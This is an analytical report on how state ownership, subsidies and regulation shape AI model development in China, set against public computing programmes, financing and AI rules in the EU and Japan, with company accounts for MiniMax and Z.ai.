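A contract can give a small shareholder much more influence than its stake alone would. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. Investors call such holdings "golden shares". DeepSeek has not published its agreement with the AI fund, so outsiders can't tell whether the fund has a board seat, a veto or only the right to see the accounts. The fund insisted on direct shares, when even Tencent had to invest through a partnership, which suggests that it wanted more than a financial return.

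China Mobile and China Telecom have influence that doesn't depend on owning shares in AI developers, because they run data centres and sell AI services to a very large number of customers. A developer short of chips has good reason to stay on good terms with them.

The government will also have a say in DeepSeek's planned listing on Shanghai's Star Market, because a listing there needs the exchange's approval and registration with the national securities regulator. Citic Securities is advising on the listing. This approval process probably gives the government more influence than any of the stakes in the table. The listing would also provide better evidence of the state's role, because a prospectus has to name the main shareholders and describe any special rights.

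### Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba

Researchers from Tsinghua University, a public university in Beijing, founded Z.ai in 2019 under the name Zhipu. Local governments became important investors in 2025. Chen reported in *Zhipu makes AI products using LLMs* that the company had raised 2 billion yuan that year, mostly from government sources, and relied heavily on official support. The investors included city funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. In July 2025, two Shanghai state investors announced another 1 billion yuan, according to DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO*.

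If those sums don't overlap, they come to 3 billion yuan, over a third of the 8.3 billion that Webull says Zhipu raised before its listing. Zhipu spent 1.6 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2025, so the 3 billion would have covered about eleven months of that spending. The House chairmen's claim that state funds keep Chinese developers in business therefore fits Zhipu in 2025 better than DeepSeek.

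The cities bought shares in Zhipu, however, rather than giving it a grant. Such an investment is a subsidy only if its terms are easier than private investors would offer. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by June its share price had risen more than 1,700%, according to Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026). The shares have fallen a good deal since, but the cities that invested early have probably made a large profit. Caproasia names the founder Tang Jie and the chairman Liu Debing as the controlling shareholders, so the city funds do not control the company.

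State-owned companies also helped as customers. The Edge Singapore reported that government backing helped Zhipu win contracts from state-owned enterprises, which prefer custom AI systems to a public cloud. This business now makes up a smaller share of Zhipu's revenue. Models installed on customers' own computers brought in 73.7% of revenue in 2025 but 13.5% in the first half of 2026, according to the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. API services now bring in nearly all the rest. Some API customers may be state bodies, but Zhipu had more than 5.8 million business and developer users by June, so it depends much less on a few large institutions.

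MiniMax became a leading Chinese developer with little state capital. It is a Cayman Islands company and names its founder, Yan Junjie, and entities linked to him as its controlling shareholders. His shares carry ten votes each on most matters. Before the company listed in Hong Kong, Alibaba owned about 15%, the video game company miHoYo 7%, the investment firm IDG 3% and Tencent just under 3%. Chinese media reported in July 2025 that a Shanghai state investment company was joining the last private funding round. Investors in that round bought only about 9% of the company in total, so any state stake from it would be small. The early investors' special rights, which included appointing directors, were due to end at the listing.

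Alibaba pays for its Qwen models mainly from its shopping and cloud businesses. In February 2025 it announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years, more than six times the size of the national AI fund. A state fund bought 1% of one of Alibaba's media subsidiaries in 2023, but no such stake is known in the unit that develops Qwen.

Alibaba's history also shows that the government can discipline a company without owning any of it. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, days before trading was due to begin. In 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. Any Chinese developer has to take the risk of such action into account.

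### What the models may say

China has published detailed rules on the content of AI services. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots or similar services to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that could undermine the state or national unity. If a service can influence public opinion, the company must pass a security assessment and register the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

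A technical standard from February 2024 says how to carry out the assessment:

- The developer samples each source of training data and excludes a source if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful under Chinese rules.
- It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable.
- It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.
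- It writes at least 500 more on subjects such as Chinese history, politics and culture that the model should answer. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a developer can't pass by blocking every sensitive topic.

In July 2024 the Financial Times reported, citing people involved, that CAC officials also put batches of questions to the models and that approval could take months. This approval process is the clearest case of the state shaping how Chinese models behave, and it also burdens developers. The EU's AI Act requires developers to meet safety and documentation requirements, but neither the EU nor Japan makes developers train a model to follow an official line on politics.

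The rules don't apply to research or to services that are closed to the public in China, but the training often stays in the models that foreigners download. In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The American government wants companies to avoid Chinese models, but others have found similar patterns. A user with the weights can undo some of this training. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 in early 2025 to answer questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings, and reported that the model's mathematics and reasoning had not suffered.

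### Party committees, passports and chips

Chinese law requires companies to let the Communist Party form an organisation among their employees, and the Party's constitution calls for one wherever there are at least three members. Roughly one Chinese adult in eleven belongs to the Party. At that rate, a company with 200 employees would have about 18 members. A Party committee at an AI developer is therefore unsurprising, and is weak evidence of who makes the technical decisions. The committee has a formal role in major decisions at state-owned companies, but its legal role at private ones is vaguer. Claims that it steers research at private companies are inference unless someone can point to a decision it changed.

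Reports of travel limits are more specific, though they all rely on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, the controls began at DeepSeek, and companies have asked senior researchers to hand in their passports. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that staff in advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad. By late September, the requirement also covered the spouses and children of some executives, even for short holidays, according to 吳 (2026), *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*.

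The legal basis is a set of published exit rules, in force since 15 September 2026, that allow the authorities to stop people from leaving China if they endanger "industrial or technological security" (AFP, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that the government could define such terms loosely and that outsiders would learn how it used them only from actual cases. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, executives of state companies and some university researchers. Extending these restrictions to private AI companies shows that the government regards their staff as a national asset, but it isn't evidence that officials tell them what to work on.

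Officials worry about losing people and technology, and their concern grew after the American company Meta bought Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, for $2 billion. Beijing later forced Meta to undo the deal. InternetUA, a Ukrainian site that summarised Bloomberg's September report, adds that the limits may push ambitious specialists to leave early in their careers, before they become important enough to restrict. European and Japanese employers could gain from that.

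Pressure over chips has affected development more directly. The CAC announced in July 2025 that it had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. The orders to Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia chips became known mainly through unnamed sources. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train R2 on Huawei's chips, and that the attempt failed. If that report is right, DeepSeek lost months of work because of state direction. Such direction may still help China in the long run if it gives Huawei the demanding customers it needs.

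The CAC also investigates the companies it is thought to support. According to InternetUA, Gizmodo reported in September 2026 that the CAC was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' questions to Anthropic's Claude. The inquiry suggests that the regulator doesn't know about everything the developers do.

### What state laboratories contribute

The best-documented technical work by a state-backed body is Wudao, a series of models from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The national science ministry and the Beijing city government helped set up the academy in 2018. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (Z.ai), led the project, and in 2021 the academy announced a version with 1.75 trillion parameters. In its interim results announcement, Z.ai traces its history from "the Wudao series to today's GLM-5 series". People, methods and experience clearly passed from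 a public laboratory to a private company, but Z.ai's recent models are so different from those of 2021 that it is hard to say how much the early work still contributes.

Other companies worked with state laboratories in the same period. The government-funded Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen provided computing power for Huawei's PanGu-α in 2021 and worked with Baidu on a 260-billion-parameter model later that year. The Shanghai AI Laboratory still publishes open-weight models under the name Intern. It also shares its methods openly, so developers in Europe and Japan can use those methods as easily as developers in China.

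DeepSeek's technical reports list its own employees as authors. Some of its research papers have co-authors at two public universities, Peking and Tsinghua, but companies everywhere write papers with academics. One of those papers, on reducing the computation models need to handle long texts, also had an author at the University of Washington.

The state's largest contribution to DeepSeek may be educating the company's employees. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution studied about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers and found in 2025 that more than half had been trained at public universities and had never left China to study or work. France, Germany and Japan also train engineers at public expense, so this gives China an advantage only to the extent that it trains more engineers or keeps more of them at home.

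### American allegations of state control and military links

DeepSeek had no known state shareholder when Lehane called it "state-controlled" in March 2025, and gained its first known one fifteen months later. OpenAI, which competes with DeepSeek, cited no ownership records for the claim in its submission. OpenAI later wrote that Zhipu had received more than $1.4 billion in state-backed investment. That is more than the 8.3 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) Zhipu raised from all its investors before listing, so OpenAI's figure is either too high or includes something other than share purchases.

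In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party alleged that DeepSeek sent American users' data to China through systems connected to China Mobile, which the United States government lists as a Chinese military company. The evidence was code on DeepSeek's login page, which the security company Feroot had found two months earlier and independent experts had confirmed for the Associated Press. In tests from North America, nobody saw data reach China Mobile, but the experts couldn't rule it out for other users. China Mobile's investment in 2026 created a financial tie that didn't exist when the committee made the allegation, but it doesn't prove the allegation.

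In June 2025, a senior State Department official made a more serious accusation, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official also said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the Chinese armed forces and related bodies. Reuters could not independently verify the claims, and DeepSeek did not answer its questions.

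Procurement records are good evidence that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models, but much weaker evidence that the company helps it. Anyone can download the weights, and a contractor can install them without DeepSeek's knowledge. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had done the same with Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. Meta said they had broken its terms, and few people concluded that Meta worked for the Chinese military. A contract with DeepSeek, a payment to it or a joint project would be much stronger evidence. American officials have not published evidence of any of these, though they may have intelligence they can't release.

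In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which means that American suppliers need a licence to sell to it. The department said Zhipu had advanced China's military modernisation through AI research, but gave no details. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. In the same month the Pentagon added Tencent and CATL, now DeepSeek's largest outside investors, to its list of Chinese military companies. Both called this a mistake. The legal definition includes companies that contribute to China's defence industry through civilian technology, so a listed company doesn't necessarily make weapons or take military orders.

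Alibaba has faced a similar accusation. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that the company helped the Chinese military target the United States. The newspaper could not verify the claims, and Alibaba called them "completely false".

American officials also cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, an argument that doesn't depend on evidence about any particular company. The law requires organisations and citizens to assist the intelligence services, and a company would find it hard to refuse a request or even to disclose one. How often the authorities have used the law on AI developers is unknown. The risk matters most to customers who send their data to a developer's servers in China, as users of DeepSeek's own app and API do. A European or Japanese company that runs the downloaded model on its own machines sends DeepSeek no data for the Chinese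 authorities to demand, but it still has to check the model for slanted answers and security flaws.

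## What have the EU and Japan done to make AI development cheaper?

The EU gives start-ups free time on public supercomputers, and Japan subsidises the computing that developers use to build models. This helps small companies a lot, but it has not produced a model close to the leading Chinese ones. The larger programmes have been slow to start. The EU has yet to choose sites for its AI gigafactories, and the company building Japan's national model does not expect to open its own data centre until June 2028. Regulation probably explains little of Europe's position, since Japan has much lighter rules and no better results. The gap in private money explains more, as Alibaba and Tencent together invest about seven times as much in a year as Mistral raised in 2026.

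### Free computing in the EU

The EU buys supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which it runs with participating countries. The EU and its member states are putting about €10 billion into these machines and related AI services between 2021 and 2027. The German supercomputer JUPITER cost about €500 million, including several years of operation. EuroHPC JU paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each.

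By July 2026 there were 12 such supercomputers and 19 "AI Factories", according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). An AI Factory is mainly a support centre attached to a supercomputer. Its staff help companies prepare data, adapt their software to the machine and train models, at no charge to small companies.

A start-up applies online for one of three main kinds of access:

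- Playground access offers up to 5,000 GPU-hours to companies that are new to supercomputers. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.
- Fast Lane access offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours to companies whose software already runs on such machines.
- Large Scale access offers more than 50,000 GPU-hours, and outside experts review the proposals.

The application describes the company, the model it wants to build, its data and software, and the hours it needs. Applicants for the two smaller allocations can usually start within days or weeks.

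The largest Fast Lane allocation would run 23 chips for three months. At $2 to $3 an hour, the going rate for an H100 in early 2025, it would be worth $100,000 to $150,000. A typical Chinese city voucher is worth somewhat more, but its holder still has to pay part of the rent. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 used about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 56 times the Fast Lane maximum. The free hours are for research and development, so a start-up still has to rent chips elsewhere to serve its customers.

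Some developers have received far more. In 2024, the Latvian company Tilde was one of four winners of an EU competition whose main prize was 8 million hours of computing. It used 2 million of those hours on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, to train TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages, and published the weights in September 2025. A group of universities and companies trained another open-weight model, EuroLLM, on a EuroHPC machine in Barcelona to cover all 24 official EU languages. Neither model has a score on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. They may still be useful in Latvian or Maltese, which commercial developers have little reason to focus on.

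Mistral benefited from public computing too. When it released its first model in 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Italy, for "their resources and help".

### The gigafactories

JUPITER, with about 24,000 chips, is small by the standards of leading developers and serves scientists as well as companies. In February 2025 the European Commission announced much larger sites, called AI gigafactories, and EuroHPC JU invited bids for them on 30 July 2026. Up to seven sites would each have at least 100,000 advanced chips (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*). The EU and national governments would contribute about €10 billion, and the Commission hopes private investors will add €20 billion.

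EuroHPC JU and 18 member states would commit the public money to buying computing time from each site, which would make it easier for the owners to borrow the rest. Researchers, public bodies and companies could then use that time. How much a start-up saves would depend on what the public buyers charge, if anything.

The EU's call for AI gigafactories has two lots. The EU would pay up to €500 million per site in the first and up to €1 billion per site in the second, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). The second lot is for up to three projects, and each would get only €200 million at first and up to €800 million more when it expands, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. That leaves up to four sites for the first lot, so the EU would contribute at most €5 billion in total. National governments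 would have to provide the other half.

Very little of this money is certain. Stan reports that only about €1 billion was committed when the call opened. EuroHPC JU expects most of the EU's share to come from the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, a national government doesn't have to pay what it promised if no site in its country wins.

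Bids for the AI gigafactories were originally due on 12 November 2026. By 22 October nobody had submitted one, and the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). This is only weak evidence that companies weren't interested, because bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days, and the Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in 2025. But government funding was clearly a problem. In November, EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for the first lot to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). At the end of the month, it gave bidders for the second lot until 30 December. One consortium planning to bid for that lot includes the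 Spanish and Catalan governments, the bank Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing, according to El Derecho.

EuroHPC JU wants the winners to start operating within 18 months of their selection in early 2027, so the first gigafactory is unlikely to open before the second half of 2028. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that OpenAI had power at the first phase of its Abilene site within 13 months. They estimate that a year's delay costs the owner of a 100 MW American data centre about $550 million over its lifetime, compared with $338 million for losing typical state tax breaks. They advise governments to speed up permits and grid connections rather than pay subsidies. So far, the gigafactory programme instead offers money through a slow process.

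The sites will also depend on American suppliers. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the winners obtain chips.

### France and the proposed cloud law

France announced a €109 billion investment plan for AI infrastructure in February 2025. Companies and foreign investors, rather than the French government, have promised most of the money. McGeady and Riess list a €10 billion data centre by the British company Fluidstack and a €50 billion campus with Emirati investors, which together would make up 55% of the total. The government has mainly helped by identifying sites that are ready for large data centres, so builders can avoid some of the usual wait.

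France also gives researchers and companies time on a national supercomputer, Jean Zay. In 2022 an international group of researchers used it to train BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, on a computing grant worth about €3 million. BLOOM was one of the largest open models of its time, but the open models that succeeded it came from companies with much bigger budgets.

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. The act is part of the EU's effort to triple its data centre capacity and would give public bodies criteria for judging whether a cloud service is safe from foreign control, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). The European Parliament and the national governments must both approve it, so it has not yet lowered anyone's costs. The criteria might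 even raise costs for some public bodies, because a European supplier won't always be the cheapest. European cloud companies and model developers would gain customers, which could matter more to them than a subsidy.

### How Mistral pays for its models

Mistral has raised nearly €6 billion by selling shares since it started in Paris in 2023. The Dutch chip equipment maker ASML became its main shareholder in the largest investment of 2025, according to École Polytechnique's *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025).

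| Date | Amount | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | About €1.1 billion in shares | Venture capital firms, mostly American and French |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion in shares | ASML, which paid €1.3 billion for 11% |
| 2026 | €723 million in loans | Seven banks |
| September 2026 | €3 billion in shares | Samsung, PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund |

Mistral's last round valued the company at more than €21 billion, so investors received at most 14% of it for their €3 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls the round the largest share sale ever by a European technology company. DeepSeek's second funding round, a month later, was more than four times as large.

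Mistral's public investors include the roughly €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up to keep large technology companies from having to raise money abroad, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*. The French state investment bank Bpifrance, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Belgian state-owned bank Belfius also bought shares. Mistral has not said how much each of them paid. DeepSeek and Mistral both have state shareholders, so state ownership alone can't explain why DeepSeek's models are better or cheaper than Mistral's.

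Mistral borrowed to buy 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips for a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. Techzine's *Mistral raises €723M to expand its AI infrastructure* reports that the 44 MW centre will be used for both training and inference and is due to open in the second half of 2026. Gide, the law firm that advised Mistral, lists two public banks, Bpifrance and La Banque Postale, among the lenders and says Nvidia will use some of the capacity. Mistral has also announced a €1.2 billion data centre project in Sweden, where power is cheap.

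The loan works out at about $60,000 per chip, although Mistral may have paid part of the cost itself. At that rate, seven gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would cost about €37 billion, so the planned €30 billion may not be enough for seven full-size sites. Mistral's site near Paris is about a seventh the size of one gigafactory, but it will probably be useful to European developers years before the gigafactories are.

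### GENIAC and ABCI in Japan

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and NEDO, a public agency that funds industrial research, started a programme called GENIAC in February 2024. GENIAC subsidises the computing that companies and universities use to develop models. It also organises meetings where they share what they have learned, and offers prizes for useful applications. The first three rounds supported 10, 20 and 24 projects, and METI announced another 16 on 4 June 2026 (*Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models*, 2026).

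METI's fourth-round grants cover computing fees for developing a model, building tools around it and running a public trial, as long as trial users don't pay during the grant period. The grants run from late July 2026 to late January 2027. Developers have to find the computing capacity themselves and state in their application how much they will use, from whom and at what price. They can rent only from commercial suppliers, not from national universities or public research institutes.

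METI reportedly set aside about 8.4 billion yen for the first seven developers, an average of 1.2 billion yen (about $7.5 million) each. That would buy 2.5 to 3.7 million H100-hours at $2 to $3 an hour, although rental prices were higher in 2024. The average grant would have roughly paid for DeepSeek V3's final training run, but not for the experiments that made V3 so efficient or the researchers who designed it.

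ABCI is a supercomputer with about 6,100 H200 chips. It belongs to AIST, a national research institute, so GENIAC's rules appear to prevent developers from spending their grants on it. ABCI has its own scheme for large models, which lets developers reserve capacity from July 2026 to March 2027 if they take at least 32 nodes, according to ABCI (2026). Each node has eight chips, so the minimum reservation is 256 chips. Running them for all nine months would provide about 1.7 million chip-hours, or 60% of V3's final run. ABCI charges for its services, unlike the EU's supercomputers, but its reservations can last longer than GENIAC's six months, which is a short time to develop a large model.

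### One developer, from grant to model

Turing is a Tokyo company that wants to build a fully self-driving car. It won support from the GENIAC programme in February 2024, October 2024, July 2025 and May 2026, according to Washinmura's *Turing Selected for Research and Development of Robot Foundational Models (GENIAC)* (2026).

The first grant supported models that learn how traffic behaves. One result was Terra, which predicts the next video frames from a car's camera. If Terra receives a planned route, such as a left turn, it generates video of the street as it would look during the turn. Engineers can use such a model to test driving software on rare or dangerous situations without a real car. Turing published Terra's weights in late 2024, along with a test of how closely such models follow a given route.

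Turing used the second grant to develop Heron-NVILA-Lite, a family of models that answer questions in Japanese about images. It published these models too, along with a large collection of Japanese web pages and their pictures for other developers to train on. The largest models use Alibaba's Qwen for the language part, so Japanese public money went into adapting a Chinese open-weight model.

In 2026 Turing won support for models that control robots. By then it was also offering test rides to the public in Tokyo, and the fifth such event took place on 16 May. The grants produced working models that other people can use, but not a general competitor to DeepSeek, which Turing was not trying to build.

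Many other GENIAC projects are similarly specialised. Sansan, which digitises business cards and invoices, is developing a document-reading model called Cello, according to METI's *GENIAC 3rd Cohort Awardees Present Initiatives Driving Real-World AI Adoption* (2025). Preferred Networks took on a more ambitious project, using first-round support to train PLaMo-100B, a Japanese and English model with 100 billion parameters, from scratch. Spreading the money over 70 grants has given Japan a range of useful models, but each developer has had much less computing power than one large project could have had.

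### Subsidies for clouds and chips

Japan also subsidises companies that rent out computing. In April and May 2024 METI approved up to 115 billion yen (about $710 million) for six of them. Sakura Internet could receive about 50 billion yen, half the cost of a plan to install around 10,000 Nvidia chips, and SoftBank could receive 42 billion yen. As in China, such subsidies help a developer only if rental prices fall. McGeady and Riess add that Japan subsidises energy-efficient computing equipment and offers incentives for data centres in regions with surplus renewable power.

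Much more money goes to Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make advanced chips in Hokkaido. The government plans to support it with about 2.9 trillion yen ($18 billion) by March 2028, including loans and purchases of shares. Rapidus hopes to begin mass production in 2027 with a process that only TSMC, Samsung and Intel have come close to mastering. If it succeeds, Japan will have a second source of advanced chips if supply from Taiwan is disrupted. But Japanese developers can already buy Nvidia's chips, so Rapidus doesn't lower their costs now, and a new factory with low output is unlikely to be cheaper than TSMC.

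### One national model

In June 2026 Japan's government changed its approach and put a large sum into a single project. METI will provide 387.3 billion yen (about $2.4 billion) for a Japanese AI model to control robots, according to *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (Jiji Press, in Tuoi Tre News, 2026). This is the first instalment of up to 1 trillion yen over five years. Chen (2026) reports in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* that the rest depends on progress.

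The company developing the model, Noetra, has 44 investors. Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda are the core members, and the others include Preferred Networks, Sakana AI, banks and many manufacturers. NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) sets out the plan:

- From the year to March 2027, Noetra will work on a model that understands Japanese, reasons and follows instructions.
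- By the year to March 2029, it plans a model that handles text, images, video and audio together.
- By the year to March 2031, it wants a model that understands physical space well enough to work in the real world.

Noetra will start on rented computing in Japan. It plans to begin building its own site in April 2027 and open it in June 2028 with about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. The first instalment of public money could pay for all of them if each cost no more than $87,000, including its share of the building. At $60,000 per chip, the amount Mistral borrowed for an older type, about $750 million would be left over. Public money on this scale could make a real difference to what a Japanese developer can train.

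Focusing on robots also makes sense because manufacturers such as Fanuc and Yaskawa, both investors in Noetra, have factory data that Chinese and American language model developers can't collect from the internet. But China has many robot makers too, and chips due in 2028 won't help Noetra catch up before then. Noetra has promised to make its models available in stages, but hasn't said whether they will be free to download or how much they will cost.

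### The sums side by side

The table uses exchange rates of about 6.8 yuan, 161 yen and 0.87 euros to the dollar. It divides multi-year sums evenly across the years they cover. For the gigafactories, this assumes that governments spend the €10 billion from 2027 to 2034.

| Programme or company | Total | $ billion a year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU supercomputers and AI Factories, 2021–2027 | €10 billion | 1.6 | Partly spent, machines in use |
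| EU gigafactories, public share | €10 billion | 1.4 | About €1 billion committed in July 2026 |
| Japan, national model, five years | ¥1 trillion | 1.2 | ¥387 billion approved for the first year |
| Japan, cloud subsidies, 2024–2027 | ¥115 billion | 0.2 | Approved |
| Japan, Rapidus, 2022–2028 | ¥2.9 trillion | 3.0 | Partly paid |
| China, state-led data centre network, five years | 2 trillion yuan | 59 | Draft |
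| China, state investors in DeepSeek, 2026 | 29.5 billion yuan | 4.3 | Paid, in return for shares |
| Mistral, shares and loans, 2026 | €3.7 billion | 4.3 | Raised |
| Alibaba, AI and cloud, three years from 2025 | 380 billion yuan | 19 | Company plan |
| Tencent, capital spending, 2025 | 79 billion yuan | 12 | Spent |

If China's planned data centre network goes ahead as described, public spending on it will be many times European and Japanese public spending on AI computing. Without the network, the differences are much smaller. Chinese state investors put $4.3 billion into DeepSeek in 2026, while Japan approved $2.4 billion for one model. Japan's support could well be the more generous of the two, because it is aid, whereas the Chinese investors received shares that they may be able to sell at a profit.

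The gap in private money is clearer. Alibaba's plan and Tencent's spending total about $30 billion a year, though not all of that is for AI. Mistral's $4.3 billion also has to cover salaries, sales staff and expansion abroad, and will probably have to last more than a year.

### Does regulation explain Europe's position?

European business leaders often say regulation is holding them back. In a 2024 report for the European Commission, Mario Draghi, former president of the European Central Bank, counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Mistral and ASML, asked the Commission to postpone parts of the AI Act for two years.

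Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Copyright owners in the EU can forbid commercial developers to train on their work.

Japan is much more permissive. Its AI law, which parliament passed in May 2025, contains no fines. It sets up a government headquarters for AI policy, calls for companies to cooperate, and lets the government investigate harmful uses and give advice. Since 2019, Japanese copyright law has also let developers train on most published works without permission, even for profit.

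Japanese developers are not doing noticeably better than European ones, which suggests that regulation is not Europe's main problem. No Japanese developer has a score on the Intelligence Index, and the best known have raised far less than Mistral. Sakana AI, for example, raised 20 billion yen (about $125 million) in its November 2025 funding round, around one twenty-eighth of what Mistral raised in its latest.

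China is another counterexample, because its developers are well ahead of Mistral even though they have to train their chatbots to follow the official line and wait for approval. DeepSeek had overtaken Mistral by January 2025, seven months before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect, so the timing doesn't fit either. Those rules also apply to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU.

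The direct cost of the rules also looks small. If Mistral employed 50 people for compliance alone, at €150,000 each, they would cost €7.5 million a year, or 0.25% of what it raised in September. Indirect costs could be larger, for example if lawyers advise against using good training data or if customers postpone AI projects because they find the law unclear. These costs are hard to measure and would be higher for a company with ten employees than for Mistral.

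Comparing two regions can't settle whether lighter AI rules help, because Japan's smaller market may be hiding a real benefit. Other regulation, such as permits for buildings and power lines, does slow data centres in parts of Europe. But grid connections around Tokyo are also slow, and a developer that needs chips now can rent them abroad. Weakening the AI Act would not speed up permits or grid connections.

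### Capital, customers and staff

Europe appears to be short of capital for AI. A South Korean company led Mistral's latest funding round, even though the Scaleup Europe Fund took part. Japanese investors, by contrast, have plenty of money but have put much of it into American AI. SoftBank's parent group alone had invested about $30 billion in OpenAI by the end of 2025, nearly five times what the Japanese government plans to spend on its national model over five years.

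Investors may have good reasons for this, because European and Japanese developers have harder home markets. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, so Chinese developers compete mostly with one another for 1.4 billion people. Developers in Paris or Tokyo have to compete at home with better American models and cheaper Chinese ones. Japan also has only about 123 million people. The EU has 450 million and an economy about as large as China's, but it has 24 official languages and 27 national legal systems.

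Mistral sells control as much as ability. It promises customers that their data and models will stay under their own control, and says that more than 125 large companies use its technology, including Airbus, HSBC and ASML, which is also its largest known industrial shareholder. There is a real market for this control, but customers who choose Mistral mainly for that reason may not push it to match the best models.

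A lack of good researchers is a weaker explanation, at least for France. Mistral's three founders studied at École Polytechnique and École Normale Supérieure in Paris, then worked for Google DeepMind and Meta. France can therefore train people who can build strong models, but American companies with more computing power and higher salaries compete for them. Staff may be a bigger constraint in Japan. Noetra's research team is mostly engineers on loan from Sony, SoftBank, NEC, Honda, AIST and Preferred Networks. Borrowing them lets Noetra start quickly but takes experienced people away from Japan's other model developers, and some may return to their employers before the chips arrive in 2028.

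## What do Chinese developers spend, and why can they charge so little?

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese model developers listed in Hong Kong, charge customers a little more than it costs to serve them. They still lose two to three dollars for every dollar of sales, because they spend more than twice their revenue on research, and investors cover the losses. Their running costs are low largely because their models need little computing for each token. Salaries, government grants and electricity matter much less. Distillation probably saves Chinese developers some research money, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of the savings.

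### The accounts for the first half of 2026

MiniMax published its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* on 26 August, and Z.ai published its *Interim Results Announcement* for the same period on 31 August. Z.ai reported revenue of 954 million yuan, gross profit of 252 million yuan and research costs of 2,131 million yuan. The table converts Z.ai's figures to dollars at the company's own rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

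| $ million, January to June 2026 | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 116.6 | 142 |
| Cost of sales | 95.8 | 105 |
| Gross profit | 20.8 | 37 |
| Gross profit as a share of revenue (gross margin) | 17.9% | 26.4% |
| Research and development | 296.9 | 317 |
| Selling and marketing | 27.0 | 26 |
| Administration | 30.2 | 15 |
| Loss for the period | 358.0 | 308 |
| Total pay, including shares | 68.9 | 72 |
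| Staff at the end of June | 568 | 981 |

Cost of sales is the direct cost of serving customers, and computing is the largest part of it. Both companies' revenue exceeds this cost, so new customers should reduce their losses slightly.

But their prices are far too low to cover research. At the same sales volume, MiniMax would have had to charge 3.9 times as much to cover its operating costs, and Z.ai 3.3 times as much.

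The companies could also become profitable by increasing their revenue. To break even at their present margins, with other spending unchanged, MiniMax would need 17 times its current revenue and Z.ai nearly 10 times. Such growth is conceivable for Z.ai, whose revenue grew fivefold in a year, but its research costs also grew by a third.

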